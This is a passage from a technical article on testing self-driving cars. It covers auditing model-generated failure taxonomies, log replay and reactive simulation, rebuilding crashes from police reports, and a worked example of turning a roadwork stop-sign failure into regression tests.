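Xu and colleagues chose the categories beforehand, and the clips, some of which come from human driving, show hard situations rather than failures. Their criteria for special vehicles mention emergency vehicles but not school buses, although for another category they used Google's Gemini model to look for unusual objects. Like a falsification search, this kind of search finds only what someone thought to look for. It works well after a taxonomy has suggested a new failure mode, because people can then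 use it to look for cases that nobody had marked as failures.

### Auditing a taxonomy

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that there is no single correct taxonomy. An engineer should therefore check a taxonomy before using it to set priorities.

The simplest check is to watch some of the recordings. Reviewers should draw them at random and write down a cause before they see the model's explanation, which could influence them. A random sample of the whole log tests how common each category is, while a separate sample from each category tests whether its members belong together. With ten categories and 20 clips of 40 seconds from each, one reviewer can watch them all in a little over two hours. If all 20 clips in a category fit, up to 14% of the category could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Reviewers should watch all the outliers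 if there are few enough, because a new failure mode would probably appear there first.

Reviewers make mistakes too. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) warns that a model that disagrees with an official crash record isn't necessarily wrong. Two reviewers should label the same clips independently. If they often disagree, the category definitions may be too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

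Good categories can still be hard to apply consistently. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested automatically generated taxonomies of software problems, which covered 77% to 90% of the categories defined by human experts. But when several language models independently sorted the same items into the generated categories, their agreement was only 0.49 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

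It also helps to test the categories on recordings that weren't used to create them. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) does this for collections of text. A separate program draws unseen texts at random and assigns each to a category or to "none". The share of texts placed in a category shows how much the taxonomy covers. The program then looks for more examples of any category with fewer than five, and flags categories where its assignments are doubtful.

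Another check is to repeat the whole process with reworded prompts, a different order of recordings and a different model, and count how often each pair of recordings lands in the same category. A pair that stays together in nine runs out of ten probably has something in common. If a category's members scatter from run to run, it shouldn't guide any repairs. Each run has to generate new explanations as well. The taxonomy study reconciled several clusterings of a single set of explanations, so any error in an explanation carried over into every clustering.

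A model's explanation of a failure can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while it pushes a door with the other. They asked a vision-language model whether the hand with the key had acted too late. With one wording, the model's answers separated the late cases from the others almost perfectly, but with another they were no better than chance on the same images.

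Repetition can't expose an error that every model makes, and some causes aren't visible in the recording. In Atlanta a Waymo car passed a school bus because one of its rules overrode another, and in Austin one did so because a remote assistant had given it a wrong answer. The two would look much alike on video, and a model might well attribute both to the car not recognising the stop arm. The taxonomy would then group both failures under the wrong cause. Waymo could avoid this by also giving the model the software's decisions and the messages to the assistant.

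The strongest test of a cause is to change it and see whether the failure goes away. Bonin and colleagues could replay each of their 758 simulated attempts exactly. In 119 of them, the hands acted at different times and the push was also too weak. Correcting the timing alone opened the door in three, and lowering the force that the door required opened it in none. Making both changes opened it in all 119. For these failures, an engineer using a taxonomy that allows only one cause per failure would choose a repair that almost never works. When the hand with the key was late, no sensor on the robot showed whether the push had been strong enough, so better analysis of the same recording couldn't have revealed the weak push.

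If a neural network controls the robot, an engineer can also intervene inside the network. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that closes before it reaches a bowl. Nobody can tell from the outside whether the cause was a wrong estimate of the bowl's position or a command to close too early. The method looks for internal signals that are active in particular situations, for instance when the gripper is near the bowl or about to close. It names each signal after its situation and keeps the name only if it also fits runs that weren't used to choose it.

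The researchers then forced individual signals to a high value while the robot was running. For 12 of 14 signals they had linked to movements, the robot moved in the expected direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before. This shows that the signals influence what the robot does, but not that a particular signal caused a particular failure. To show that, an engineer would have to replay the failed run with the signal corrected.

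## Turning recorded failures into new tests

Before an engineer can rerun a road failure with one thing changed, someone has to rebuild the event in a form that can run again. Turning it into a lasting test takes seven steps:

1. Reconstruct the event.
2. Run the software that failed, and confirm that it fails in the same way.
3. Vary the conditions around the event to find out when the failure occurs.
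4. Write the missing requirement, if no existing one covers the failure.
5. Fix the system.
6. Rerun the new tests and the old ones.
7. Watch the road for the same failure.

The second step is easy to skip, but if the old software passes the reconstruction, a pass by the repaired software doesn't show that the repair worked. The last step matters because a fix can pass its tests without ending the problem, as happened with Waymo's school-bus incidents.

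### Replaying the recording

The quickest way to reconstruct an event is log replay. The tester feeds the recorded sensor data to the new software and compares its decisions with the old ones. The inputs are exactly what the car received, so replay is a good way to check whether the software now detects an object it used to miss.

But the new decisions can't change what happens next. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 10 metres per second and the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After two seconds the car should be 8 metres behind its recorded position, but the next image still shows the view from the recorded position.

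A simulator can instead let the tested car move freely and replay only the recorded movements of the other road users, who then don't react to it. A car that followed 8 metres behind in the recording would hit the tested car as it brakes, after those two seconds, and the test would report a collision even though braking was correct.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They ran four driving systems in 55 reconstructed scenes with two kinds of traffic. With replayed traffic, 195 of 656 episodes contained a collision that wasn't the tested car's fault, nearly always a rear-end collision. With reactive traffic, where each vehicle follows its recorded path but brakes if something blocks it, the number fell to 9. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, which could be chance. The researchers haven't tested whether their reactive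 traffic behaves like real drivers.

Learned traffic models react imperfectly too. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,636 cases in which a car departs from its recorded path, for example by turning a different way. Replayed traffic hit the car in 83% of them, though the researchers had picked cases where other vehicles would need to react. The best learned model reduced the number of vehicles that hit the car through their own fault from 0.98 per case to 0.14. The figure was only 0.01 when the same model also controlled the tested car, so a traffic model can look far better than it is if it is tested only with cars it controls.

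*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses replayed traffic in testing because the results are repeatable and don't mix errors in the traffic model with errors in the tested system. This is reasonable while the car stays close to its recorded path. But a fix is supposed to make the car leave that path, so replay is least reliable for testing fixes.

The test also has to supply the car with camera images from places where no camera has been. Li and colleagues use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, translucent blobs that a program can draw from any viewpoint. They mark a moment as trusted only if the car is close enough to its recorded path for its object detection to work nearly as well as on that path. With reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments. However, the baseline for trust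 is detection on drawn images of the recorded path, where one system's score was 30% lower than on the real images.

Image errors can change the outcome of a test. *RECAST* (2026) ran the same driving software with another vehicle drawn in several ways and got different results. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives in the CARLA simulator. On one city drive, a system failed every run with CARLA's own images and completed every run with images made from the recording.

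### Rebuilding a crash from documents

Often there is no sensor recording, only a police report, a sketch or a video. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built tests from such documents in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (2021). Of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, 72 had enough documentation and met their other criteria. Engineers at an outside firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The Waymo researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with the company's software, which gave 91 tests.

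When the researchers put the software in the driver's place, they adjusted the starting point so that the two road users would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the original driver had been speeding, a car that obeyed the limit would have arrived later and missed the crash by luck. The other road user never took evasive action, and the researchers ran each test five times and kept the worst result.

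In 52 tests, the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, and no collision occurred. This is unsurprising, because most of those drivers had run a red light, pulled out without enough room or drifted out of their lane, which the software is designed not to do. The other 39 tests, where the software had to respond to someone else's mistake, are more informative. It avoided 32 collisions and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, were unchanged.

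Each crash had essentially one reconstruction, usually without the surrounding traffic. Scanlon and colleagues note that the software avoided some collisions only narrowly. A slightly different speed could have changed those results. The tests also cover only how the software handles human mistakes, so they don't show whether it makes mistakes of its own, such as driving around a school bus to clear its path.

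Researchers have since automated much of the reconstruction. *AC3R* (Huynh, Gambi and Fraser, 2019) generated simulated crashes from police reports, and participants in a large user study judged them accurate. *SoVAR* (2024) recreated reported crashes on roads that differed from the originals, succeeding in 93% of attempts at intersections, 82% on straight roads and 73% at T-junctions. AC3R recreated none of these crashes because the roads differed in length and width from those it used.

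*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) instead rebuilds the actual crash site from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and uses a language model to estimate where each vehicle started. From 100 US crash reports, it produced 52 simulated crashes in CARLA. Of the other 48 reports, 17 failed because the method can't handle bridges and tunnels, 18 because data were missing or inconsistent, and 13 because the simulated vehicles didn't collide.

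A TRACE reconstruction counts as a match if the crash happens within 5 metres of the reported place, each vehicle is turning or going straight as reported, and the points of impact are roughly right. But the program steers both vehicles towards the reported place, which partly ensures that the crash meets the 5-metre rule. The criteria also don't include how long each driver had to react, which largely determines whether a tested car could avoid the crash.

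Video can supply details that a report leaves out. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turns dashcam footage of roadworks in 17 US cities into simulated scenes with real distances and map positions. The simulation gives the driving software the positions of objects directly, so it can test how a car drives through roadworks but not whether its cameras detect the cones.

*The Case for Negative Data* (2025) questions whether simulations built from crash reports are realistic enough to support any safety claim. The match rates above don't establish whether they are, and are more useful as evidence that a report can supply a starting point for tests.

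### Making many tests from one event

Details missing from a crash report can be varied across tests. Safa and colleagues use a language model to convert a crash report and sketch into a description in which unknown speeds and positions are probability distributions, then draw as many tests from it as they need. The description also names the traffic law that someone broke, which serves as the test oracle. Compared with human readings of the reports, the model got 98% of the movements and 97% of the oracles right. The 2,000 variations consistently produced the intended violations, but a tester also needs variations that pass to learn which conditions matter.

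Another approach makes the recorded event more dangerous. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) has a language model adjust speeds and distances until a collision or other unexpected behaviour occurs, without contradicting the written account. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SG-CADVLM* that 88.1% of the scenarios they generated from crash reports were critical or high-risk, compared with 31.2% for earlier methods. These percentages don't measure how closely the scenarios match the crashes.

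Even a simple event gives a large family of tests. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes rear-end crashes with four parameters: the two vehicles' speeds, the distance between them and the front vehicle's acceleration. Varying these in small steps gives 60,480 combinations, which would take 21 days to simulate at 30 seconds per run. The parameter ranges come from reconstructed crashes with outliers removed, so they may exclude the most unusual crashes.

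### One failure worked through

Suppose a self-driving car reaches roadworks where one lane is closed. A worker is holding a two-sided STOP/SLOW sign with STOP facing the car, but the car drives past. According to the log, the software detected a stop sign and then discarded it because its map had no stop sign there.

Engineers rebuild the scene and run the old software 20 times. The car drives past the worker in 18 runs, so the reconstruction reproduces the failure. They then add a stop sign to the software's map and change nothing else. The car now stops in all 20 runs, which supports the explanation in the log.

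Next they decide which facts define the failure and which just happened to be true that day:

| Fact in the log | In the new tests |
|---|---|
| A worker directs traffic with a handheld sign | Fixed |
| The map has no stop sign there | Fixed |
| The car approached at 12 metres per second | 5 to 15 metres per second |
| The sign turned to STOP when the car was 70 metres away | 40 to 100 metres |
| The sign faced the car | Turned away by up to 45 degrees |
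| It was midday and dry | Day or night, dry or raining |
| The road | 30 roads with different layouts |

The old requirements covered collisions and the stop signs on the map, so the recorded drive broke none of them. With $c$ for the distance in metres from the front of the car to the worker, negative once the car has passed, the new requirement is

$$\Box\big((\text{stop} \wedge c \ge 40) \rightarrow (c > 0)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,60]}\;\text{slow}\big).$$

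If the sign shows STOP while the car is at least 40 metres away, the car must stay behind the worker until the sign shows SLOW. In every test, the worker turns the sign within 60 seconds. The 40-metre minimum makes the rule fair because a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 36 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

A car that stopped for every worker and never moved again would also satisfy this formula. The engineers therefore add a rule that the car must set off within 10 seconds of the sign showing SLOW if the road is clear. They also add scenes in which a stop sign is lying on the back of a lorry and the car should carry on.

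After the fix, 299 random runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1% of such situations. At 30 seconds each, these runs take about two and a half hours. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs, also without a failure, or about 25 hours. The fleet's logs can supply realistic frequencies for the conditions in these runs.

Suppose the engineers had responded to the failure only by adding a stop sign to the map at that one site. The car would pass every test there, at any speed and in any weather, and still drive past the next worker on another road. To catch this, a separate team keeps 10 of the 30 roads secret, along with some tests in which the worker uses a red flag. If the car passes all 299 runs on the known roads but fails 45 of 150 on the secret ones, the fix is too narrow. Once the engineers have used those results to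 improve the fix, they need new secret tests.

The company then adds the tests to its collection for regression testing, the practice of rerunning old tests after every change to the software. The change in this example affects all signs missing from the map, so it could make the car brake for a stop sign in an advertisement. In a large collection, some tests will fail by chance. If each of 5,000 tests fails once in 1,000 runs for reasons unrelated to the change, every release will produce about five such failures, so engineers should repeat failed tests before attributing the failures to the new software.

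Finally, the company searches its logs for encounters between its cars and workers holding signs. If the fleet has 400 of these encounters a week, it takes seven and a half weeks without a failure to show that the failure rate on the road is below 0.1%.

In this example, the log supplied the worker, the sign and the conflict with the map, none of which the testers had included in their tests. It also helped check the simulator, because if the old software had stopped in all 20 runs, the simulation would have been missing something, perhaps glare on the sign. Simulation let the engineers test the explanation based on the log by changing only the map.

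### Preparing for the last failure

Developers who test against known failures risk tuning their system too closely to those failures. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that judging the software by their small set of crashes alone could overfit its design to them. They also expect automated cars to have crashes that don't appear in records of human driving, for example because other drivers misread what the car is about to do.

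One reply is to create variations of each reconstruction. Waymo varies such events and adds them to a collection of thousands of scenarios, which also draws on driving studies and its own road tests. Variations and secret tests can show whether a fix works beyond the recorded case, but they stay close to failures already seen, so tests based on the worker's sign wouldn't have included a flooded road.

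Regression testing also has the more modest purpose of stopping old faults from returning. Waymo's school-bus failure supports the objection, because the company knew of no earlier cases and a collection built only from past failures would probably have missed it. But tests built from that failure can now catch it if it returns in a later release. The pass rate on such tests is still a poor measure of safety, since developers keep working on the software until it passes them.
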